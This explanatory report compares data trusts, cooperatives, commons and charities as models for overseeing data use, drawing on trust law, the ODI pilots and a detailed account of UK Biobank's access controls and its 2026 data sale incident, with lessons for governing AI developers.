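# What failed and successful data trusts reveal about governing AI developers

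## What data trusts are and which bodies are compared

In the strict sense, a data trust is an arrangement in which trustees manage data, or legal rights over data, under a legal duty to named beneficiaries. People also use the term loosely for almost any independent body that looks after data on behalf of others. Both are kinds of data steward, a broader term for any body that decides who may use a pool of data, for what purposes and on what terms. A data steward can be a charity, a company, a members' association or a hospital committee.

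The term "data trust" caught on in the late 2010s. In 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti recommended data trusts to the UK government as a way for organisations to share the data that artificial intelligence needs. A year later Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed one for a new district of Toronto. According to an essay from the Global Solutions Initiative, a consulting and software market soon grew around the idea. A similar problem of control arises with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable current AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their overseers are the bodies whose job is to check them, whether those bodies are part of the company, work for it under contract or have powers set by law.

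### Why anyone sets up a data steward

The usual way to govern personal data is consent. An organisation sets out its terms, and each person accepts or refuses them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) describes several weaknesses in this approach. Terms are long and hard to follow, and many people take an interest only once they hear that someone has misused their data, when redress is slow. Refusing is often unrealistic because jobs and public services run on the same digital systems. Much of the harm also comes from many small uses that each looked innocuous, so no single request gave people a reason to refuse.

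The underlying problem is that individual users lack bargaining power. A company loses almost nothing when one user takes their data away, so it has no reason to negotiate with that user. It would have to negotiate if a hundred thousand users threatened to leave together. One person's consent also does not cover everyone the data concern. A genetic record, for example, contains information about the person's relatives.

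Pooling also creates most of the data's value. A researcher can learn almost nothing about the causes of a disease from one patient's file, but may be able to find which genes raise the risk by studying half a million. The Ada Lovelace Institute group noted that people normally put property in trust to manage the value it already has, whereas data rights gain much of their value when a trustee pools them.

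Somebody then has to hold the pooled data, and both sides have reasons for distrust. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, a 2021 study by researchers at the Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), describes two ways in which useful data goes unused. In "data hoarding", organisations withhold data because they misjudge its value or the risk of sharing it. In "data fearing", people avoid a service or withdraw consent because nobody has dealt with their worries. The study's British example is a government plan to open the health records of 55 million patients to planners and researchers, which ministers postponed in 2021 after critics objected that patients had no meaningful say.

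### One request, four kinds of steward

An imaginary town of 20,000 people has its medical records in one database. A drug company offers £300,000 to use the records, with the names removed, to develop a diabetes test that it will sell.

If the residents have placed their rights over the records in a data trust, the trustees decide whether the test and the money are worth the risk to privacy. The trustees owe the residents a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act only in someone else's interests. They must therefore judge the offer from the residents' side alone, and within the purposes set by the trust's founding document. They need not hold a vote unless that document requires one. A resident who thinks the trustees have failed in their duty can ask a court to enforce it.

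A data cooperative is a data steward owned and governed by the people whose data it holds. The members, or a board they elect, vote on the offer. They may take the money or turn it down because they dislike the company, and they don't owe anyone the kind of justification a trustee must be able to give. Real cooperatives differ in how much they let individual members decide. At Driver's Seat, an American cooperative of ride-hailing and delivery drivers, the board approves every sale of data, and a driver who objects can only withdraw. At the Swiss health cooperative MIDATA, each account holder decides which studies may use their records.

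A data commons is a shared data resource that its contributors maintain under common rules. In an open commons, the contributors set the terms in advance, and a company may use the data without anyone approving its request as long as it follows those terms, for example by publishing whatever it adds to the data. The terms make it a commons. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, follows the economist Elinor Ostrom in distinguishing a commons, where a defined community makes and monitors the rules, from open access, where anyone can take anything. A commons may also exclude outsiders. Open terms suit maps much better than medical records, which few towns would share this way even with the names removed.

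Many stewards fit none of these three types. In the town, a charity might hold the records and appoint an access committee. The committee checks that the applicants are real researchers and that the project serves the charity's purpose, then has the company sign an access agreement, a contract that sets the terms for an outsider's use of the data. The residents agreed to this in general terms when they joined, and they have no vote on the diabetes test. UK Biobank works roughly this way.

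A resident who is unhappy afterwards can sue under the trust, or vote in the next board election in the cooperative. In the open commons the resident can do very little, because the company already has its copy of the data. The charity may let the resident leave, but it cannot easily affect work that the company has finished.

The legal form still leaves much undecided. According to the Global Solutions Initiative essay, a trust's founders can design it to be democratic or autocratic.

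### Most data trusts are not trusts in law

Most bodies called "data trusts" are not legally trusts. Hall has since written that she and Pesenti used the term broadly, for any institution that helps organisations look after data in a trustworthy way. In 2018, staff at the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, found several broad definitions in use and chose one. The ODI's *Defining a data trust* gives the definition as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data", which a company or a charity could meet. The ODI later added a fiduciary duty to the definition, modelled on trusts that hold land for a local community, and it has counted UK Biobank as a data trust.

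The best evidence on practice comes from the GPAI survey. Of its 45 respondents, 22 ran or were building a steward of some kind. Seven of these said their projects did everything on the researchers' list of what a data trust does, including appointing expert trustees with strong fiduciary duties, but when the researchers checked, they could not confirm any of the seven as a data trust. One respondent had not named the project, two projects had not started, two made technology for data trusts, and one preferred not to use the label. The seventh was Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain the data that platforms hold on them, and the researchers found no clear evidence that it had trustees with such duties. Only one practitioner reported having looked into trust law, and most had set up limited companies, foundations or non-profits.

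The survey was small and is now five years old, and nearly three quarters of its respondents worked in Europe. Newer projects still call other legal arrangements data trusts. The Choral Data Trust Experiment, which manages a set of choral recordings for AI, runs its agreements through a company, Serpentine LLC, according to *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (2024). Trust law imposes duties that a court will enforce, but it also creates obstacles for founders.

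### The four cases

UK Biobank, a registered charity dating from 2003, holds genetic, lifestyle and health data from 500,000 British volunteers. In April 2026, it confirmed that someone had put de-identified data up for sale (Digital Health, *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*, 2026). De-identified records lack names and other direct identifiers, but a determined person may still be able to trace them to individuals. UK Biobank closed its research platform and planned to reopen it in phases from September.

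OpenStreetMap is a world map database that volunteers began in 2004 and still edit. The OpenStreetMap Foundation, a small non-profit, publishes it under a licence that lets anyone use the data on certain conditions. Both hobbyists and large companies now rely on it.

The comparison includes health data cooperatives, mainly MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative developed by ETH Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences. It opened in 2015 to store its users' health data and share them with the studies each user picks. It was still running in 2021, when the GPAI researchers chose it as a case study, partly for its maturity.

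Sidewalk Labs proposed the Urban Data Trust to steward the data that sensors and cameras would gather in its Toronto district. The company abandoned the whole project in 2020, before the trust held any data. It blamed economic uncertainty, but the GPAI researchers suspected that local opposition mattered more.

### Three questions for every steward

The most practical of the three questions is whether a steward has enforceable control, meaning control that still works when the party under it wants to break the rules. In the town example, the drug company might sign the access agreement, copy the records to its own servers and then pass them to a partner abroad. If the steward can only sue, the remedy may come too late or in the wrong country. A steward that never lets the records leave its own computers can cut the company off the same afternoon. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*,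 similarly argues that UK Biobank's vetting of applicants before they get access does not govern where the data go next.

Capture means that a steward or overseer comes to serve the interests of those it is supposed to check. This can happen without a bribe. If the drug company paid the salaries of the town's access committee, the members would know that the company could end their jobs, and they might approve requests without proper scrutiny while still believing they were independent. Capture can also happen at the design stage, when the party being overseen writes the rules.

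Legitimacy is the justified acceptance of a body's authority by the people it affects. The acceptance must be justified because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute group warned, people sometimes trust systems that do not deserve it. Hall, in her foreword, cited the Toronto controversy as proof that calling something a trust is not enough. The public may also distrust a careful steward if nobody consulted them before setting it up.

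The answers can differ for the same body. A steward with perfect technical control may be completely under the influence of the company that built its computers, and a cooperative that its members love may be helpless when a data buyer breaks a contract. A single verdict on each body would therefore hide most of what we can learn from it.

### Failure, success and the limits of four cases

"Failed" and "successful" are rough labels, because a body can succeed at one task and fail at another. UK Biobank has been a great success in medical research, and scientists around the world have published thousands of papers using its data, but its control over those data broke down in 2026. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) confirmed that data offered for sale had been taken from its cloud platform in breach of the access agreement. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote in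 the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that the data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year.

The Toronto trust never ruled on a request or faced a company that wanted to break its rules, so nobody can know how it would have performed, even though it looks like the clearest failure of the four. It does provide evidence about its design and how the city's residents received it. The cooperatives are even harder to classify as successes or failures, because one that stays small and keeps its members' confidence has arguably done what its founders wanted, while doing little for medical research.

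The four cases also cannot give a failure rate for any type of steward. They are very few, and people know about them partly because of how they turned out. The Toronto plan became famous because it collapsed in public, and OpenStreetMap because it grew. Stewards that close quietly after a year leave little to study, and the GPAI survey suggests that many could do so. Four in five of the practitioners' projects were under five years old or not yet running, and most relied on grants, public money or private investment.

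The bodies also differ in too many ways at once to isolate the effect of their form. OpenStreetMap holds street maps, while UK Biobank holds genomes. If OpenStreetMap has had less trouble with leaks, the main reason is that it publishes everything, not that it is a commons.

A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. One breach by researchers who had signed an agreement shows that a signed agreement can fail, and the details show how it failed. Those details need some care because much of the record comes from the stewards. For example, UK Biobank's own Oversight Committee conducted the inquiry into the 2026 breach.

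## Trustees' legal duties and why few data trusts rely on them

The legal trust developed in medieval England as a way to enforce promises about property. A crusader might put his land in a friend's name before he left, on the understanding that he would get it back. If the friend kept the land, the ordinary courts could not help, because the friend was now its legal owner. The court of equity, however, forced such owners to honour the arrangement. Common-law countries still use trusts for inheritances, pensions and charities.

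### How a trust works

Suppose a grandmother gives a solicitor £50,000 to hold for her granddaughter until the girl turns eighteen. The grandmother is the settlor, the person who sets up the trust and writes its terms. The solicitor is the trustee, the granddaughter is the beneficiary, and the money is the trust property. The solicitor becomes the money's legal owner, so the bank follows his instructions, but he may use the money only for the granddaughter. She can take him to court even though she never signed a contract with him, and if he goes bankrupt, his creditors cannot claim the money.

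Suppose the solicitor buys himself a flat with the trust money. The court can order him to repay the trust from his own savings or treat the flat as trust property, in which case the granddaughter also gets any rise in its value. It can also replace him as trustee. If he gave the money to his brother, the court can usually make the brother return it, but a car dealer who sold the solicitor a car without knowing about the trust could keep the payment.

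A trustee's duty is stricter than the ordinary duty of care. A driver is liable for an accident only if they drove less carefully than a reasonable person would. A trustee must also be loyal, which means they may not profit from the role beyond any agreed pay, even when the beneficiary loses nothing.

Courts can use these powers on money more easily than on medical records. In the imaginary town with the £300,000 offer, a trustee might own shares in the drug company and vote for the sale. A court could make that trustee hand over any profit and leave the board, but it could not restore the residents' privacy.

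### The proposal for bottom-up data trusts

In 2016, the computer scientist Neil Lawrence suggested that people could use trusts to gain some power over companies that hold their data. Three years later, he and the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix worked out a full proposal in *Bottom-up data Trusts*. They suggested that people pool their legal rights over personal data and appoint independent trustees to use those rights for them. Members would be both settlors and beneficiaries.

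The rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and the version of it that Britain kept. A person can ask an organisation for a copy of their data (access), have some of it sent elsewhere in a usable format (portability) and sometimes have it deleted (erasure). Few people use these rights. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations had never received an access request, although the right was over fifteen years old. A trustee could make the requests for all the members at once, and could demand erasure from a company that broke the trust's terms.

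One of their examples is supermarket loyalty cards, which record what households buy more reliably than people report what they eat. A trust that favoured medical research could state in advance that its members' card data should go to dietary studies, on certain conditions. Other trusts might try to earn as much money as possible or to keep risk low. People would choose the trust that suited them and switch when they changed their minds. Some trusts might consult their members constantly and work much like cooperatives, but with fiduciary duties.

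Delacroix and Lawrence opposed making the companies that collect the data the trustees. The American law professor Jack Balkin had proposed offering such companies incentives to accept limited fiduciary duties towards their users. Delacroix and Lawrence replied that a company cannot be loyal to its users while it has to make money from their data for its shareholders. They compared it to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes. They also valued a rule that shifts the burden of proof to the trustees, who must show that they acted loyally and prudently if a beneficiary sues.

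The weakest part of the plan is how members leave a trust. Many smart devices record a whole household, so it is unclear which data a departing member may take. The right to erasure also has large exceptions. Researchers can refuse to delete data if doing so would seriously damage their study, and a company can sometimes refuse if it has an overriding legitimate interest in using the data. Organisations have a month to answer an access request, whereas Delacroix and Lawrence thought an efficient system would need answers in milliseconds.

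They also worried that only people who already understood the risks would join. As a possible remedy, they suggested placing everyone else in a publicly funded default trust, as some countries do with pensions, and often reminding people that they could leave. They thought this was paternalistic enough to require great caution.

### Whether anyone can hold data in trust

Also in 2019, the ODI published a legal report that it had commissioned from two law firms and Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London. They concluded that a data trust could not legally be a trust in any country that has trusts. They reasoned that a trust exists only where a trustee holds property for someone, and that data are not property.

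English judges have given some support to the claim that data are not property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1978), the court held that the confidential information in an exam paper was not property. In a 2014 case about a database of magazine subscribers, Lord Justice Floyd explained that the disk storing information and legal rights such as copyright are property, but that the law has never treated the information itself as property. Marinotti, in *Data Types, Data Doubts & Data Trusts*, complains that people use "data" for personal information, digital files and trade secrets alike, though each needs different legal treatment.

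Delacroix and Lawrence answered that a trustee always holds a right. Even when the trust concerns land, the trustee holds their right to the land. The clearest example is the bank account in which a solicitor keeps clients' money. The account is a right to be paid by the bank, and courts have long accepted that solicitors hold this right in trust for their clients.

In Oxford Law Blogs' *Data Trusts and Defining Property*, the trust lawyer Ben McFarlane added a second reply, that whether something counts as property depends on why a court is asking. An ordinary debt counts as property when a court is deciding whether it can be held in trust, but not when it is deciding whether a stranger must pay for interfering with it. Judgments that refuse to treat information as property for one purpose therefore don't settle whether a data trust is possible. In a dispute between the boxing promoters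 Don King and Frank Warren, English courts allowed a trust over contracts that their holder had no power to transfer.

McFarlane accepted that a mere freedom to do something, such as walking down the street, probably cannot be held in trust. On that reasoning, a steward that possessed a file but had no legal claim against anybody would have nothing to put in the trust, whereas a contractual right to use a database would easily qualify. The ODI's lawyers were therefore right that bare information is a poor basis for a trust, but wrong to rule out data trusts altogether.

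### Handing data rights to a trustee

It is harder to say whether people can hand over the rights that Delacroix and Lawrence had in mind. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people appoint a non-profit body to complain to the regulator, go to court and, if national law allows, claim compensation on their behalf. The article does not mention access, portability or erasure. Delacroix and Lawrence concluded that people could not yet transfer those rights to a trustee and that lawmakers would have to intervene. McFarlane called the transfer "a big 'if'". The Data Trusts Initiative (2021), a research programme at the University of Cambridge, was still funding a project on the question that year.

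The boxing case does not solve this problem, because the promoter kept the contracts in his own name. By analogy, each patient would keep their data rights and hold them for the trust's benefit, so the trustees would still need the patient to make every request. People can often authorise an agent, such as a solicitor, to send an access request for them, but the agent follows their instructions and they can dismiss the agent at any time. A steward authorised by a hundred thousand people could send requests for all of them, but it would struggle to promise a company that they would stick to a deal.

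Delacroix and Lawrence argued that a national law making data rights transferable would probably not breach EU law, since companies would owe the same duties as before. They also pointed out that a company or a contractual scheme would face the same obstacle if it tried to use these rights on people's behalf. The gap in the GDPR is therefore a reason to doubt bottom-up stewardship of any kind, but not a reason to prefer companies to trusts.

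### What the pilots tried

The ODI ran three government-funded pilots between December 2018 and the end of March 2019. One, with the Greater London Authority and the Royal Borough of Greenwich, looked at parking spaces for coaches and electric cars and at sensors that control the shared heating in a council housing block. Some useful data on charging points and car clubs was commercially sensitive, and the companies that had it might have let an independent body hold it. The organisers interviewed officials, held workshops and tested ideas with the public.

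For the second pilot, the ODI worked with WILDLABS, a conservation technology network, on the illegal wildlife trade. One idea was to pool photographs so that software could help border officers recognise banned animals and animal products. Another was to share camera-trap pictures and sound recordings to train systems that would raise alerts in real time. The interests of the academics who collected such data conflicted with those of the developers who wanted to build tools with it, and the ODI thought trustees with binding responsibilities could help. In the third pilot, the ODI and the waste charity WRAP looked at how businesses in a food supply chain could share figures on what they throw away.

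None of the three pilots appears to have led to a working data trust. They were short feasibility studies that ended in reports and designs, and WILDLABS was still looking for money to build its trust when the Open Data Institute published the findings in April 2019. The institute also states that its data trusts "are not legal trusts", although they borrow ideas from them. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Data Trust* (2021), written by lawyers, plans another body for the food industry around a choice of corporate structures and a set of contracts.

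The Data Trusts Initiative set out to test bottom-up data trusts. It began with one for Brixham, a small fishing town in Devon, and one for Born in Scotland, a study of pregnancy and child development (Gardner, 2022). According to published accounts, the Brixham project aimed to give residents a say over their data, but it is unclear whether the project ever took charge of any.

The Born in Scotland team asked whether fiduciary duties could give participants more influence than the broad consent they usually give when they join a study. According to the University of Warwick's *About the Project*, the team hoped to build a pilot trust. The university's *Research Outputs* page lists a blog, an animation and an infographic. Jessica Bell, who led the project, was due to present its lessons in a talk called *Data Trusts for Health Research* at a conference in December 2025, but the talk did not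 go ahead.

The best-documented pilot is the General Practice Data Trust. It followed the postponed British plan to collect family doctors' records, from which more than a million people opted out within a month. Devaney (2023), who led the pilot, wanted to learn why they had opted out and whether a data trust would persuade them to opt back in. The researchers surveyed 184 patients and 86 doctors, interviewed 18 people and held two focus groups with 22 participants. They found broad support for medical research and deep suspicion of private companies. Patients wanted control over who used their records, and some feared that a data trust would end up with "a compliant board of trustees". The focus group members were recruited through a patients' charity newsletter, so they probably knew more about healthcare than most people do.

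This pilot did not aim to set up a working trust. Its final proposal, set out in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2024), was a charitable incorporated organisation, a British legal form designed for charities. It can own assets and sign contracts in its own name, which a traditional charitable trust cannot do because it has no legal existence apart from its trustees. The proposed organisation's trustees would have fiduciary duties, and voting members, who could include patients, would be able to elect and remove them. Redhead and colleagues note that Bell also favours charity law.

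### The case for contracts and companies

Reed took his argument further with Ng in *Data Trusts as an AI Governance Mechanism*, a response to a Singapore government consultation on AI governance. They found only two of the five legal models in the ODI's report likely to be suitable, a set of contracts or a company. They recommended combining the two and adding audits and some oversight by a regulator, so that consumers could be confident about how organisations used their data.

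Their preference makes practical sense even if one rejects the property objection. A company can own a database, hire staff and sue a user who breaks an agreement. Without a company, trustees have to sign the contracts personally and may have to pay if something goes wrong. Lawyers and lenders also know how companies work. Founders who mainly want to share data may not want strict trustees. Porcaro (2021) quotes the ODI's Jack Hardinges, who warned that data trusts would often add "a fairly significant degree of friction" to sharing.

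The drawback is that a company's directors owe their duties to the company. Mills & Reeve's *Structure of a data trust* warns that they may have to put the company's interests ahead of the public's, and Redhead and colleagues rejected an ordinary company for the same reason. Reed and Ng's audits and regulator would have to provide the protection that a trustee's loyalty provides in a trust. Delacroix and Lawrence doubted that a contract or company could easily reproduce a court's power to supervise trustees and step in.

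The two sides also had different users in mind. Reed regards data trusts as useful when several organisations pool data, and such organisations can read and negotiate a contract and afford to sue. Delacroix and Lawrence were thinking of individuals who can do none of those things. A contract may work well for the supermarkets in a food waste scheme but leave their customers unprotected.

### Who can sue

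In a trust for beneficiaries, a single resident of the town could sue the trustees, even if every other resident was happy with the diabetes deal. But only beneficiaries can sue, and a genetic record also describes relatives who never joined the trust. Delacroix and Lawrence suggested a family trust, in which a person entrusts their genome for the benefit of their children or other relatives, who could then sue in their own right.

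A trust can instead serve a purpose, such as curing diabetes. English law generally refuses to recognise a purpose trust unless the purpose is charitable, because nobody would have a claim against the trustees. The Attorney General can sue a charity's trustees on the public's behalf. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, can do so with the Attorney General's agreement. Anyone else who wants to sue needs a sufficient interest in the charity and usually permission from the Commission or a court.

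Founders whose purpose is not charitable can use foreign law. McFarlane mentions the Cayman Islands, whose law allows private purpose trusts that an English court would recognise under an international convention. There the right to sue belongs to an "enforcer" named under the trust's terms, so the trustees' accountability depends on that person's willingness to act. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in choosing the AI company's directors, is also a purpose trust, under Delaware law.

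The proposed trust for family doctors' records would be a charity, and its beneficiaries would be the general public. Patients who had joined as voting members could vote against trustees whose decisions they disliked, but patients could not sue as easily as the granddaughter could. Much would depend on the regulator, and Redhead and colleagues doubt that the Charity Commission has the resources to oversee such a large trust. Parliament could give the job to another body, but many of the patients concerned had lost trust in NHS England, the obvious candidate.

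UK Biobank is also a charity, and its aim is to benefit humankind. Its volunteers have rights under data protection law and can withdraw, but giving their data does not make them beneficiaries who can sue its trustees for disloyalty.

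## Control by holding the data: UK Biobank

Without a trust beneficiary's right to sue, UK Biobank's volunteers depend on how well the charity controls the researchers who use their records. It can bind researchers by contract, through what it calls a Material Transfer Agreement. It can also keep custody of the data by holding them on its own computers, where it decides who has access. For twelve years it relied almost entirely on contracts. In 2024 it moved most research onto its own platform, but it was still not inspecting the files researchers took away when the data appeared for sale in April 2026.

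### How a researcher gets access

Suppose a cardiologist in Lyon wants to study sleep and heart disease. Under UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2022), she registers online with her CV, her publications and details of her department. Staff aim to decide within five days whether she is who she claims to be and is a genuine researcher. Every colleague on the project must register too. She then submits a plain-language summary, the scientific reasoning and a list of the data she wants. Most applicants ask for data on all the volunteers.

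One team of staff checks that each application is complete, and another judges whether the project is feasible and counts as health-related research in the public interest. Staff approve ordinary applications and refer contentious ones, and any they want to refuse, to an access committee. UK Biobank deliberately keeps the review light and does not try to "second guess the science" unless a project looks untenable, absurd or unethical. Universities and companies face the same test, in Britain and abroad, although UK Biobank does not accept institutions in countries under British, American or EU sanctions.

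After approval, the cardiologist has 90 days to pay a fee and get the access agreement signed. The terms are not negotiable. Her institution may use the data only for the approved project. It must not sell them, pass them on or try to identify anyone, and it must delete them when the project ends, normally after three years.

UK Biobank also gives each project its own code numbers for the volunteers. The cardiologist and a geneticist in Toronto would see different numbers for the same person, and only UK Biobank can convert them back. It keeps that ability so that it can add researchers' results to its own records. Because each project has different codes, UK Biobank can also often work out which project received a file that turns up where it shouldn't.

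Once a researcher has the data, most of the checking is on paper. Each institution declares in an annual report that it is following the agreement, and UK Biobank staff compare its publications with the project they approved. The Oversight Committee described these declarations as a "real-time mechanism" of oversight, although institutions make them once a year and are reporting on themselves.

UK Biobank presents its controls as an application of the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of one published by Britain's Office for National Statistics in 2003. Organisations use it to check whether their data, projects, people, settings and outputs are safe. For the first three, UK Biobank removes identifying details, approves projects and vets researchers. For safe settings it pointed to the security rules in its access agreement, and for safe outputs to its review of researchers' publications.

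Other stewards have stricter rules. According to Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*, researchers can use that British study's data only in highly secure computing environments, and nothing comes out except through an "airlock". An airlock, or output check, is an inspection of every file leaving a secure platform, to stop people taking out individual records. The campaign group medConfidential (2026) suggested that a UK Biobank board member who had talked publicly about following the Five Safes "probably feels deeply misled". UK Biobank's claim to follow the Five Safes was true on its own definitions, but anyone who knew the framework from secure platforms would have assumed that somebody was checking the files.

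### Twelve years of downloads

From 2012, approved researchers downloaded the de-identified data and worked on them at their own institutions. The Oversight Committee defended this by saying that the software behind today's secure platforms was not available then. That is a fair defence of the original decision, but it weakens with each later year. In the UK Health Data Research Alliance's *TRE Green Paper*, British organisations committed to secure environments where researchers bring their analysis to the data instead of receiving extracts. They added that access to existing research cohorts, which include UK Biobank, would not necessarily change.

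At first, UK Biobank let researchers download only the data they needed to test a stated hypothesis. When genetic data arrived in 2016 and 2017, UK Biobank began to release broad datasets for exploration, and many more applications came from abroad, especially from the United States. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received copies of the data.

UK Biobank treats an institution that receives data as an independent controller under data protection law, meaning that the institution decides how to process the data and is responsible for them. UK Biobank can remind the institution of its duties, audit it or ban it, but it cannot see or delete the institution's files.

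According to the Oversight Committee, UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before the change in 2024. About 700 institutions whose agreements have run out have not confirmed that they deleted their data. The committee did not present the 700 as part of the 1,500, so the two numbers do not give a rate of non-compliance. Some of the 700 may have deleted the files and ignored the reminders, and UK Biobank has no easy way to tell them from the institutions that kept the data.

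A researcher's confirmation that data has been destroyed does not prove that it has. UK Biobank's guide for researchers, *Confirming data destruction in AMS*, asks a project's lead to check backups, snapshots and synchronised copies before making the declaration on the institution's behalf. *Closing your project* adds instructions for wiping phones and physically destroying removable drives. A lead researcher who has forgotten a former colleague's laptop could still sign in good faith. The access agreement lets UK Biobank audit these deletions, and the Oversight Committee recommended that it start with the riskiest cases.

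Many copies got out through carelessness. Journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers posted volunteers' records along with it on GitHub and similar sites. UK Biobank responded publicly after The Guardian reported on this in March 2026. Once a file is on a public site, anyone can copy it, and UK Biobank may never learn who did. Threats of legal action do little to prevent these leaks, since the researchers did not mean to break any rule. The Oversight Committee concluded that the way to prevent them was to leave researchers with as few downloaded files as possible.

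The harm depends on whether anyone can attach a name to a record. UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years in which a researcher or outsider identified a volunteer without that volunteer's cooperation. The Oversight Committee accepted that this could happen and called for a new statistical analysis that takes recent AI models into account. Old copies matter mainly because a file that is hard to trace to anyone today may become easier to trace in ten years, and by then UK Biobank will have no way to withdraw it.

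### A platform with an unguarded exit

UK Biobank first built a platform because few institutions could download or store the complete genetic sequences of 500,000 people, which take up petabytes. Wellcome, a large British research charity, provided £20 million, and the Research Analysis Platform opened to all researchers in September 2021. An American software company runs it on cloud computers in Britain. For nearly three years, researchers had to analyse whole genome sequences on the platform but could still download most of the other data, including health outcomes.

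In May 2024 UK Biobank decided that new projects would have to do all their work on the platform. By the end of August, its platform provider had gone through thousands of existing workspaces and marked all the files UK Biobank had supplied as non-downloadable. But about 3,000 projects already under way could keep their earlier downloads until their contracts ended, and about 200 institutions obtained exemptions. The exemptions began after medical imaging researchers abroad objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed.

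The platform's weak point was how it handled results. Researchers have to download their graphs, tables and summary statistics because journals require them. The platform therefore blocked downloads of files that UK Biobank had supplied but allowed users to download files they had made themselves. A user could open a table of volunteers' health records, change it slightly and save it as a new file, which the software would treat as the user's own work and allow them to download.

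UK Biobank had foreseen this trick. Its 2022 procedures told researchers not to add a "0" to a genetic sequence to pass it off as derived data. UK Biobank later extended the rule to other kinds of data and repeated it in compulsory training, but no software enforced it. The platform's operator monitored for unusual downloads only after they had happened. Although UK Biobank now held the data, it still relied on researchers to keep their promise not to take them out.

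An output check would have closed the gap. UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, given the number of platform users, so it decided to develop an automated system. Wellcome funded it in 2024, consultants helped draft an outline in spring 2025, and the tender opened in February 2026. For the 20 months between the download block and the incident, researchers could take out uninspected files. The Oversight Committee's risk adviser noted that UK Biobank already ranked the loss or publication of data as its highest strategic risk.

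medConfidential accused senior staff of knowing about the weakness and keeping it from others. The record supports the first half of this charge, since UK Biobank was busy designing the missing check. The second half is harder to accept as it stands. Board papers from September 2025 included a timetable for building the airlock, and NHS England and the government had agreed that year that family-doctor records would stay off the platform until it existed. These bodies must therefore have known that there was no output check. Whether the volunteers knew is another matter.

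### The April 2026 incident

On 14 April 2026, UK Biobank received an email from a researcher, presumably in China, who asked to remain anonymous and warned that someone was selling volunteers' data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or access to summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers, and at least one of these covered all 500,000.

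Staff investigated the listing in the email by posing as interested buyers. The seller sent screenshots, which staff traced to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there then reported that a postgraduate not registered for the project had logged in as a registered colleague, exported the data and advertised them.

The story from Tongji Hospital was similar. A company that monitors the internet for UK Biobank obtained a sample of the data on offer, and staff matched it to a project at the hospital. The project's lead blamed a temporary employee who had got in through a registered researcher's account.

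The remaining listing included a screenshot with code numbers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher in Beijing contacted the seller, examined the dataset and replied that it was not the one the hospital had received. UK Biobank then analysed the dataset and found that it had gone to a different project, at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the Beijing project's code numbers came to be in the listing.

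UK Biobank banned the Xiangya, Tongji, Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union hospitals, and said it might reconsider the last two when its investigation ended. It also followed up a second anonymous warning, about a Chinese training company called MUMDATA, whose teaching materials contained a screenshot that staff linked to a project at Soochow University.

On 23 April, the minister Ian Murray told the House of Commons that accredited organisations had made "a legitimate download of legitimate data", and he objected to the word "leak" (Hansard 2026). By June, however, the hospitals were pointing to people who had never registered. If the hospitals are right, UK Biobank had vetted the account holders but did not stop them, or people near them, from sharing a login.

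Much of this story comes from the hospitals, which had an obvious interest in blaming a junior outsider. The Oversight Committee acknowledged that it relied heavily on their accounts and had little chance to verify them. It did not know who the sellers were, what they wanted or who stood to gain. UK Biobank has obtained the platform's logs going back to mid-2024, but they may be incomplete. UK Biobank's code numbers were good evidence of which project a file had come from, but they could not show who had taken it.

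UK Biobank's supporters have argued that downloading all its data would cost £1.5 million. medConfidential pointed out that this figure includes every raw genetic sequence and image. The tables offered in China would have been far smaller.

UK Biobank's monitoring had missed the listings, and the Oversight Committee's risk adviser thought that UK Biobank might not have known about the sale without the anonymous email. This is a serious limit on contracts, because a steward can only act on a breach it knows about.

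### Which measures worked

Shutting the platform was the most effective measure. Staff began closing it on the morning of 23 April, about an hour before Murray's statement, and every running analysis stopped. UK Biobank could do this without a court or any researcher's cooperation. Murray told MPs that the government had insisted on the closure, while the Oversight Committee listed it among steps that UK Biobank had suggested and ministers had agreed to. UK Biobank is independent of the government, but it depends on public bodies for funding and health records, so it had strong reasons to do what ministers wanted.

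The closure affected everyone on the platform, though almost all of them had done nothing wrong. UK Biobank emailed the news to 28,582 researchers, and some soon wrote back about thesis deadlines and funded projects. In *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, a notice to researchers, UK Biobank's chief executive Rory Collins promised not to charge them for storage or interrupted jobs, and to extend their projects. But the closure could not affect copies of the data outside the platform. In April 2026, about 1,200 unfinished projects still held data downloaded under the old rules.

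Alibaba's removal of the listings also worked, though UK Biobank did not control the removal. UK Biobank had already written to the institutions and to Alibaba's complaints address, and it hired a Chinese law firm to send take-down notices. On 20 April it asked the British government for help. By the next morning the listings UK Biobank had reported were gone, and Alibaba removed new ones as they appeared. Alibaba later began searching automatically for any mention of UK Biobank. Murray thanked the Chinese government, which had worked with the British embassy in Beijing.

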